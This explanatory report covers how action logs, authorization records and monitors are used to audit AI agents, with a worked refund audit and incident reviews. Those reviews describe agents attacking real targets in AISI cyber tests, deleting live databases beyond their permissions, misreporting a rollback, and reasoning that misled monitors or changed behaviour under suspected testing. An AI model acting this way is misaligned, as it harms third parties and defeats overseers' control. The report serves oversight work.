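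None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities, already in use before the dates above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

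The rules apply to other high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that releases an agent in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely.

### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard, builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both were unfinished, with the first at final draft and the second open for comment by national standards bodies, a stage called enquiry.

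iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the first duties apply. The wait may be shorter, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. In that case, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that products which follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements.

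The draft of prEN 18229-1 defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. Under that definition, the agent's failure to pay G-118 before 18:00 would count as an event, even though there was no tool call to record. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

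The draft's test of traceability is less demanding. The logs must let an authority or provider verify that the system worked as the marketed version should and stayed within its intended purpose. A 510-dollar refund could pass that test even if Marsh had approved only 150 dollars, because the shop's agent is meant to pay refunds.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The draft called for entries during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, with details such as error codes, retries and timestamps. It also called for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but set no fixed format. The summary does not mention a separate record kept by another party.

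### The privacy cost of a fuller log

A customer who complains about a late parcel may mention an illness, a divorce or a new address. If the harness logs the whole ticket, that information stays in the log for at least as long as the shop keeps it. A second writer that records all traffic with the model stores another copy. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but the version they stored was 2.78 times the size.

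The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. According to VDE, the ISO draft would include user identities only where privacy permits and would not require operators to keep every log indefinitely.

The shop can limit the second copy to what it needs to check payments. The gateway could record the order number, the amount, the time and the grant, and leave out the customer's message. An auditor could still find a missing or altered refund, but could not tell whether the harness had changed the customer's words.

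A fingerprint (hash) of the message would reveal such a change without storing the text again. However, the fingerprint of a short text, such as a phone number, can expose the text, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all possible phone numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the shop keeps the random number secret.

The same technique helps when a customer asks the shop to erase her data. Deleting an entry from the middle of an ordinary hash chain would make the rest fail verification. If the chain contains only fingerprints, the shop can delete the message and its random number from separate storage, and the chain will still verify.

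## Checking the log against the permissions

At the end of 2 November 2026, an auditor wants to know whether the shop's agent stayed within its permissions that day. She collects the grants Marsh issued, the log the harness wrote, and a statement from the payment processor, the outside company that moves the money. The figures in this example are invented.

Marsh issued five grants. The log lists 50 refunds, five of them above 100 dollars. The processor's statement lists 52, six of them above 100 dollars. These are the large ones:

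| Order | Grant | Amount in the grant | Amount in the log | Amount on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5519 | G-117 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 5527 | G-118 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 5533 | G-119 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 5541 | G-120 | 150 | 510 | 510 |
| 5548 | G-121 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 5552 | None | | No entry | 275 |

The other 46 refunds on the statement were for 100 dollars or less, so the policy allowed them without a grant. The log has entries for all of them except a 40-dollar refund on order 5536.

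### What the auditor can find with each set of records

| Records | What she can establish | What she cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Marsh permitted five refunds, 1,020 dollars in all | Whether the agent paid any of them |
| Log | The harness recorded 50 refunds, five above 100 dollars | Whether Marsh permitted the large ones, and whether the list is complete |
| Grants and log | Four large refunds match their grants, and one entry has 510 dollars against a grant for 150 | Whether the agent paid refunds that the harness did not log |
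| Grants, log and statement | The harness failed to log two refunds, and one of them, for 275 dollars, had no grant | Whether each customer deserved a refund |

The auditor has to compare the amounts in the grants and the log, as well as the number of entries. If she only counted entries, she would find five large refunds and five grants and conclude that nothing was wrong.

The problems she finds need different corrections. The 510-dollar payment was wrong, but the harness logged it accurately. The 40-dollar payment was fine, but the log was wrong. The agent paid the 275-dollar refund without permission, and the harness failed to record it.

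### Tracing in both directions

Auditors test occurrence and completeness separately, starting from a different record each time. To test occurrence, the auditor looks on the processor's statement for the payment in each of the 50 log entries, and finds all 50. To test completeness, she looks in the log for each of the 52 payments on the statement, and finds only 50.

If L is the set of refunds in the log and P the set on the statement, the two results are:

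L \ P = ∅ (every logged refund happened)

P \ L = {5536, 5552} (two refunds have no log entry)

An auditor who picks entries from the log can never pick a missing one, however many she checks. According to Zhao, auditors test completeness by starting from an independent source, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing from it into the company's books. By default, there is no independent source to check an agent's log against.

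A match also has to cover the details. Suppose the harness had logged the refund on order 5541 as 150 dollars. The log would then agree with G-120, and the statement would have an entry for the same order. Only the amount on the statement would expose the mistake.

The auditor should decide how to treat ambiguous entries before she starts. For example, a refund that the agent sends at 23:59 on 2 November may appear on the processor's statement for 3 November. If she decides which day it belongs to only after comparing the records, she can create or remove a discrepancy.

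### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao's definition of an auditable claim requires this kind of preparation. The auditor and the operator must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the shop, the claim could be that every refund the agent paid on 2 November was either at most 100 dollars or matched a valid grant for that order and amount. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet the definition because it specifies none of these things.

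The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Neither the grants nor the log alone is enough to tell whether the shop's claim is true. Together, they show that the 510-dollar refund contradicts it. The statement confirms that this refund was paid and shows another violation, a 275-dollar refund.

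One violation in the 52 refunds would contradict the claim. This test is stricter than an ordinary financial audit because Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality, the threshold below which auditors disregard an error. An operator who finds this too strict could make a weaker claim in advance, such as that at least 95% of refunds complied. The day's records would support that claim, because 50 of the 52 refunds (96%) complied.

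An action can be a violation because something is missing, such as a grant. Before finding such a violation, Zhao requires the record that should contain the missing item to be complete for the period in question. In a worked case, an invented firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and each email with an attachment needs a grant. The log entry for one email cites no grant, but the firm has lost an hour of the authorization server's records in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is undecidable, because the grant may have been among the lost records. Zhao would report the loss as a separate fault in record-keeping, because otherwise an operator could benefit from losing records.

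It is unclear who sent another email in the same case. The firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. Similarly, at the shop, if Marsh also pays refunds through the agent's account at the processor, she may have paid the two unlogged refunds herself. Separate accounts for people and agents would show who acted.

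### Why one refund can refute the claim

A single refund can contradict the claim, but supporting it requires an independent record, however many entries the log has. Zhao proves this under a simple model of the audit. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may omit actions, but never invents them. An independent writer, such as the payment processor, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records.

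A *world* is one possible history of the day, including the records it leaves. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The proof starts with a lemma about two worlds that leave exactly the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that uses only the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

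If only the agent uses its account at the processor, the processor's accurate records show that the agent made the 275-dollar refund. If Marsh's record of grants is also complete and out of the agent's reach, the absence of a matching grant means that none existed. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits the records, and it would be even if the shop had lost the rest of the log.

To see why support is harder, suppose that the agent had paid only 150 dollars on order 5541 and that the auditor has no statement from the processor. Every large refund in the log now matches its grant. Two worlds fit these records:

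| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the log | 50, all permitted | The same 50 |
| Unlogged refunds | None | 275 dollars on order 5552, without a grant |
| Grants | Five | The same five |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

By the lemma, the verdict must be "undecidable". Five thousand matching entries would not change this, because the harness could still have left out one more refund. Signatures and hash chains don't help either, because they protect only recorded entries. The processor's statement does help, because it would differ between the two worlds.

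The same argument applies to approvals. If the independent records don't include the amount Marsh approved, they could be the same even if she had approved a different amount.

Independent coverage is necessary for support, but Zhao doesn't claim it is sufficient. If the shop paid some refunds through another processor, this processor's statement would not rule out a violation among those refunds.

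The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also optimistic, since a harness in the *Hearsay* experiments added false material to its record. If a harness invented a 510-dollar refund, its log could contradict the claim even though nothing had gone wrong, so the auditor should confirm a payment with the processor before reporting it as a violation. Zhao has not yet tried the method on real records, so nobody knows how long such checks take or how often auditors would get them wrong.

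### When one field is missing

A log entry can lack the fields that would make it useful, so *Auditable Agents* measures two things separately. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields that the record preserves for those actions.

The shop's log covers 50 of 52 refunds, or 96%. Suppose each refund needs four fields (order, amount, time and outcome), and the harness left out the amount every time. Fidelity would be 75%, but the auditor could not tell from the log which refunds exceeded the 100-dollar limit.

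*Auditable Agents* states this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and let R be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the relevant entries together. To decide whether the agent complied, she needs every required field:

F ⊆ R

If any field in F is missing from R, this condition fails and the policy is undecidable, however many events the harness logged. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. An operator can use it as a test before deploying an agent, by listing the fields each rule needs and comparing them with the fields the harness will write.

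The proposition is too strict for policies that combine several conditions. Suppose the shop forbids refunds after 18:00 and also forbids refunds above 100 dollars without a grant. A refund at 19:12 breaks this policy whatever its amount, so the auditor can report a violation even if the log omits the amount. She can learn more from an incomplete log if she checks each condition separately.

Reconstruction after the event also has limits. *Auditable Agents* describes a technique that hides statistical signals in each agent's wording when several agents write a text together. When the logs were missing, the technique attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. That can help establish who wrote something, but it doesn't recover an amount that nobody recorded.

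### Auditing a log that is still growing

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, showed how to check as much of a policy as an incomplete log allows. Their algorithm takes a log and a policy and returns a *residual policy*, which contains only what remains to be decided:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ

Here L is the log, φ is the policy and ψ is the residual. Given the log, each basic statement in the policy is true, false or unknown. The algorithm replaces the true and false statements with their values, leaves the unknown ones in place and simplifies the result. For example, if p is unknown, "true and p" becomes p, and "false and p" becomes false.

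Suppose the shop's policy for refunds above 100 dollars has three conditions. There must be a matching grant, the customer must get an explanation within 24 hours, and the complaint must be justified. The auditor runs the algorithm at 18:00 on 2 November and again the next evening. For order 5527, she gets these values:

| Condition | 2 November, 18:00 | 3 November, 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| A grant matches the order and amount | True (G-118) | Already settled |
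| The customer gets an explanation by 14:11 on 3 November | Unknown | True (sent at 09:30) |
| The complaint was justified | Unknown | Unknown |

After the first run, the residual is "the customer gets an explanation by 14:11 on 3 November, and the complaint was justified". After the second run, the only remaining question is whether the complaint was justified, which Marsh has to answer.

The policy applies to every large refund, including future ones. The algorithm handles this by finding the refunds already in the log, reducing the policy for each of them, and adding a clause for the rest:

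reduce(L, ∀x (c ⊃ φ)) = ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ ∧ ψ′

In this formula, c is the condition "x is a refund above 100 dollars", ψ₁ to ψₙ are the residuals for the refunds found so far, and ψ′ is the original rule for any refund not yet checked. A program has to be able to look up c in the log, so that the list of refunds is finite.

Garg and colleagues proved that each run of the algorithm finishes, that the residual gives the same answer as the original policy however the log grows, and that the residual contains only statements whose truth the log leaves unknown. The auditor can therefore keep the residual and discard the parts she has settled. This works only if later information never overturns an earlier value. If she discovers in December that the harness invented an entry, she has to go back to the original policy.

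They also distinguish four ways in which a log can be incomplete, all of which can occur at the shop:

| Kind of incompleteness | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Subjective: a person has to judge | Whether the complaint was justified |
| Future: it has not happened yet | Whether the explanation will arrive in time |
| Spatial: another system holds the record | The grants, if the auditor has only the harness's log |
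| Past: events may be missing | The refunds on orders 5536 and 5552 |

No grant in Marsh's records covers 510 dollars on order 5541, but the algorithm reports a violation only if the auditor can assume that the records are complete up to that time. If not, the algorithm does not rule out a matching grant that turns up later. Zhao, using a different model, sets the same condition for violations that consist of something missing.

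Garg and colleagues applied the method to the 84 clauses on disclosing information in the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which protects medical records in the United States. Of the 881 basic statements in their version of those clauses, 578 required human judgment. They estimated that a program could settle every statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. For most of the law, then, the algorithm shortens the list of questions a human auditor must answer. A refund policy that depends on amounts and grant numbers should leave her with fewer questions than a privacy law does, but she will always have to judge conditions such as "the complaint was justified".

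### Checking the steps of a run

The shop may also require the agent to handle a large refund by checking the complaint, obtaining a grant, paying the refund and notifying the customer, in that order. *Conformance checking*, a branch of process mining, compares a prescribed process like this one with the steps recorded in an event log.

This comparison covers duties as well as permissions. An agent that never sends a required notice to the customer has done nothing without permission, but it has still departed from the process.

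*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main methods. Rule-based checking turns the process into separate rules, such as "a refund is always followed by a notification", and tests each one. Token replay runs the recorded steps through a model of the process and counts the places where the model doesn't allow the next step. Alignment, the most advanced method, looks for the permitted sequence of steps closest to the recorded one.

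Here is the alignment for a run that skipped the grant:

| Prescribed | Check | Grant | Refund | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Check | (missing) | Refund | Notify |

Steps that match cost nothing. A prescribed step that is missing from the log is a *model move*, and a recorded step that the process does not include is a *log move*. In the simplest version, each of these costs 1. The run then gets a score called *fitness*, which Vitale, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction*, define as:

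fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment)

The best alignment has one deviation, a missing step. The worst alignment matches nothing, so all three recorded steps count as extra and all four prescribed steps count as missing, for a total of seven deviations. The fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

A score of 0.86 is high for a refund that nobody authorized. A run that obtained the grant but did not notify the customer would get the same score, although skipping an email is much less serious than acting without permission.

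Averaging makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the auditor uses all the shop's systems to piece together the steps for the six large refunds of 2 November. The refund on order 5552 was made without a grant and scores 0.86. The other five followed every step and score 1. They include the 510-dollar refund, because the agent obtained a grant before paying it and the basic method ignores amounts. The average is 0.98, although two of the six refunds broke the policy. If she uses only the agent's log, the refund on order 5552 is absent and the average is 1.

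Rehse and colleagues write that few organizations use conformance checking partly because it focuses on the order of steps, and that researchers have extended it to cover data and the people responsible. An extended version could compare the amount in the refund step with the amount in the grant step.

An alarm for low fitness scores would not reliably catch the skipped grant. Vitale and colleagues explain that such thresholds have detected anomalies poorly, mostly because of noisy data and poor process models. In one dataset they examined, a high percentage of normal runs had a fitness below 0.75. A threshold low enough to accept those runs would also accept a run at 0.86. Their method also records how much each activity contributed to the mismatches, so the shop's auditor would see that the problem was the grant.

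She could also raise the penalty for a missing grant. If it were 10, and the penalty for every other mismatch were 1, the fitness would fall to 1 − 10/(3 + 13), about 0.38. But somebody has to choose that penalty, and many correct steps in a long run would still dilute it. It is safer to report each broken permission rule by name and use the score only to compare runs that broke no essential rule.

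*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies conformance checking to AI agents. Its rules concern the order, number and arguments of tool calls, and each rule has a weight. The score is 1 minus the share of the total weight that belongs to broken rules. The software also reports the result for each rule, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the score alone. Elkoussy and Perez warn that the choice of weights strongly affects the score.

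### Making the comparison during the run

The same rules can check a finished run or a run in progress. To check a run in progress, the software adds each proposed tool call to the steps so far and tests the whole sequence before the call runs. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules about duties that the agent can still meet, such as notifying the customer, until the run ends.

They tested seven models on multi-step tasks with simple arithmetic tools. Five models followed the procedures better when the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the same call if the agent repeated it. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results for four of the seven models, because an agent can't correct its mistake once its run has ended. Nothing was at stake in these tasks if an agent failed to follow the procedure. For a 510-dollar refund,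 the shop would want a block that the agent could not override by repeating the call.

The 2011 algorithm can also run live if a policy involves no human judgment or future duties and the program has all the relevant past logs. The 100-dollar limit meets these conditions if the monitor can read the grants.

What a live monitor can decide depends on what the operator tells it. Take the call to refund 510 dollars on order 5541:

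| What the monitor receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The call | The agent wants to pay 510 dollars |
| The call and the policy | The refund needs a grant |
| The call, the policy and the grants | The refund breaks the policy, because G-120 is for 150 dollars |

To catch the 60-dollar refund for a parcel that arrived on time, the monitor would also need the manager's instruction and the carrier's delivery record.

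When Anthropic was deciding what the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode should read, it found that a version given only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. This version had no record of what the user had permitted, so it could judge only whether each action looked risky. Adding the user's messages fixed this.

The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when the company also gave it the agent's own messages and tool-call results. Anthropic suspects this is partly because the longer transcript is harder to follow.

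The monitor also needs a list of what belongs to the organization. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository that the user is working in. Users can add their company's other repositories, storage and internal services. If they don't, the classifier may treat a routine upload to the company's storage as a leak. The shop's monitor would similarly need a list of the email addresses that belong to staff, customers and the carrier.

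A live monitor must also decide quickly and trade missed violations against false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because an agent on a long task makes many ordinary calls, and frequent interruptions would make the product hard to use. A shop could reasonably make the opposite choice for large refunds, since Marsh would have to answer only a few false alarms a day.

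IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents after each session ends. A language model looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it reads the agent's internal reasoning as well as its tool use.

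The two companies' choices fit the different jobs of their monitors. Anthropic's classifier decides alone whether an action runs, so a persuasive explanation from the agent could immediately let a harmful action through. OpenAI's monitor selects cases for people to examine, and the agent's reasoning may help them understand what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary.

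A review after the session can answer questions that a live monitor can't yet answer, such as whether the agent ever notified the customer, but by then the money has gone. *Auditable Agents* measures this delay as the time between a violation and the earliest moment when anyone could identify it from the records. With access to G-120, a live monitor could identify the 510-dollar refund before the agent paid it. Simple checks like this need not slow the agent much. The paper reports one test of a tool built by members of the same team, in which checking each call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

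The 275-dollar refund is harder to detect because the harness never logged it. If the monitor gets its information only from the harness, it has no record of the refund to compare with the grants, and the violation goes undetected until the processor's statement arrives. The shop could shorten that delay by having the processor notify the monitor of every payment as it happens. Placing the monitor at the gateway would be better still, because the gateway receives every refund from inside the sandbox before any money moves.

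## Which failures each record catches

An operator can check an agent's action before, during or after execution. The table compares these checks across six kinds of failure and lists the record that each result depends on.

| Failure | Sandbox or policy engine | Live monitor | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Blocks it, using the authorization record, if the action can't take another route | Flags it, using the authorization record and the actions so far | Finds it by comparing the action log with the authorization record |
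| Permitted but harmful action | Misses it, because the authorization record allows it | May flag an unusual pattern in the action log | Finds it if the action log or an outside record shows the harm |
| Action outside an unwritten scope | Misses it, unless a broad ban in the authorization record happens to cover it | May flag it by comparing the action log with the user's instruction | May find it in the same way, with more time and a person to judge |
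| Forged or stolen authority | Misses it if the credential looks valid, though the issuer's list of grants would expose a forgery | May flag unusual use of the credential in the action log | Finds a forgery by comparing the action log with the issuer's list, and a theft if the owner disowns the action |
| Unrecorded action | Blocks it if the authorization record forbids it, since blocking needs no log | Misses it if the harness's log is its only source | Finds it only with a second writer's record |
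| False report by the agent | Misses it, because it checks tool calls and not statements | Flags it by comparing the report with the action log | Finds it in the same way, or from an outside record if the log is also in doubt |

A policy engine enforces the authorization record as written, so if the record is too broad, the engine permits actions that the record should not have allowed. The action log can still expose these actions, but only if they were logged and somebody compares the entries with other information. Proposals for containing models that their operators do not trust therefore generally rely on both records, using the authorization record to limit what a model may do and the action log to review what it did.

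Several well-documented incidents can be used to test the table. They differ in what the agent or intruder had permission to do, what the logs contained, and how people discovered each incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several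 cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. The sandbox between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, so the conduct was at most weakly permitted.

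The agents also did not always respect their limits. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, though near-impossible tasks may make overstepping more likely.

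AISI had transcripts of all the runs but no monitor designed to follow them live. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched all 122 transcripts, using software and expert readers, to find out what else had happened.

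The alarm came from a record of network traffic that neither the agents nor their harness wrote. It showed only that the traffic was unusual and had no information about the test's scope. Staff needed the transcripts to establish what the agent had done. They also had to compare its actions with limits that were partly unwritten before they could call them unsanctioned.

An agent whose traffic looked ordinary might not have set off the alarm. AISI evidently took that possibility seriously. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

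### What the October replay found

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers used software to summarize the most serious run up to just before the attack, and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the target.

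With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit prohibition was far more effective than the 16 facts from which the model could have inferred it. This supports writing down an agent's scope, but a rule that the agent breaks about one time in eight can't replace a block. The rate is uncertain, because 3 in 25 gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would usually put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary, so the rate might be lower in practice.

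Other models' answers also differed from their actions, as Mythos 5's did. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Pochampally found a milder gap between judgment and action in DelegationBench.

The researchers also built 100 simulated challenges, each with a specified target, and measured how often a model attempted the final stage of an attack on a different target.

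| Developer | Model | Runs that reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two models at 0% held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An auditor who saw only the action logs would find no completed attack by either model, but GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if the attack had been easier.

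The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because these models often suspected that they were in an alignment test and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do with real tools.

### Monitors that the agent's reasoning misled

In a separate assessment, Anthropic examined four of its own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The written record of internet access therefore did not match the actual settings, and only the settings affected what the agents could reach.

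One model, Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as in scope because the exercise network could reach it and it shared the fictional target's name. The same confusion between ability and permission affects services with broad credentials. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

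Anthropic then tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another set of monitors reads a model's reasoning after the run. These would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

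This case belongs in the last row of the table, although the false statement was part of the agent's reasoning and not a report to a user. A monitor can expose a false statement only by comparing it with something the agent did not write. Here, the responses from outside systems contained considerable evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

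The audit had gaps too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search overlooked some transcripts, including one that had recorded a January 2026 incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

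### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent in the chat to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records.

Lemkin's freeze was a clear authorization record in ordinary language. But the agent still had credentials that could change live data, and no program checked its commands against the freeze. The block listed in the first row of the table happens only where something enforces the rule, so here the freeze was only text for the agent to take into account.

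Lemkin published parts of the chat, in which the agent acknowledged that it had deleted the data without permission. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. He could find out that the agent was wrong about the rollback only by testing it.

### PocketOS: a credential broader than the task

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its coding agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. When its credentials did not match, it searched for others, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the live database.

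In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane blames both Cursor and the hosting company, Railway. Crane reports that one call to Railway deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The token used for the call was created for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage.

Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the company's programming interface ran any valid request from anyone with a valid token, so the agent got the same response a deployment script would have. A log entry with only the token and the command would also look the same in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from it that an agent had used the token for something the token's owner never intended.

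Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Another customer lost a storage volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, also reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. If the list is accurate, PocketOS, like Lemkin, had written rules that nothing enforced. But the model wrote the list afterward in answer to a question, so it is not a log of what happened and is weak evidence of why. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

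Neither Lemkin nor Crane needed an audit to discover the loss, because a live application can't run for long without its database. In the PocketOS case, the log mainly helped trace the cause. Railway later recovered all of the company's data.

### Forged tokens in Exchange Online

The clearest documented case of forged authority did not involve an AI agent. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

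Exchange Online used signed tokens to decide who could open a mailbox. The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to forge tokens. The key should not have worked for organizations' mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks. Every forged token therefore passed authorization, and a decision record would have shown a series of properly approved requests.

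The State Department discovered the intrusion from a different record, a log called MailItemsAccessed, which has an entry each time somebody opens or synchronizes mail. Its security staff had written a rule that searched this log, and on 15 June 2023 the rule raised an alert. According to an advisory that the US agencies CISA and the FBI published that July, the entries listed an application that did not normally read mail in the department's environment.

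The Board notes that the activity behind the alert could have been normal and that the same rule had raised false alarms before. Staff decided to investigate anyway, and without that decision the accurate log entry would have been passed over. They reported the activity to Microsoft the next day.

Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a more expensive licence. The State Department had one, but many other customers did not and could not have run the same check. The tokens had passed every check in both groups, but only customers with the more expensive licence could read a record of what the tokens did.

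### What better records might have changed

An explicit ban on involving outsiders would probably have reduced unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. The replay is the best evidence for this, but it also suggests that some would still have happened. A list of permitted download sites, enforced by the network, would have been more reliable, since AISI had granted internet access mainly so that agents could fetch tools. But restricting access would have made the test less realistic, which is why AISI left it open.

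AISI believes that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's testing incidents at several organizations had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This slightly overstates the failure at AISI, where general monitoring did raise the alarm, though possibly days after the first action.

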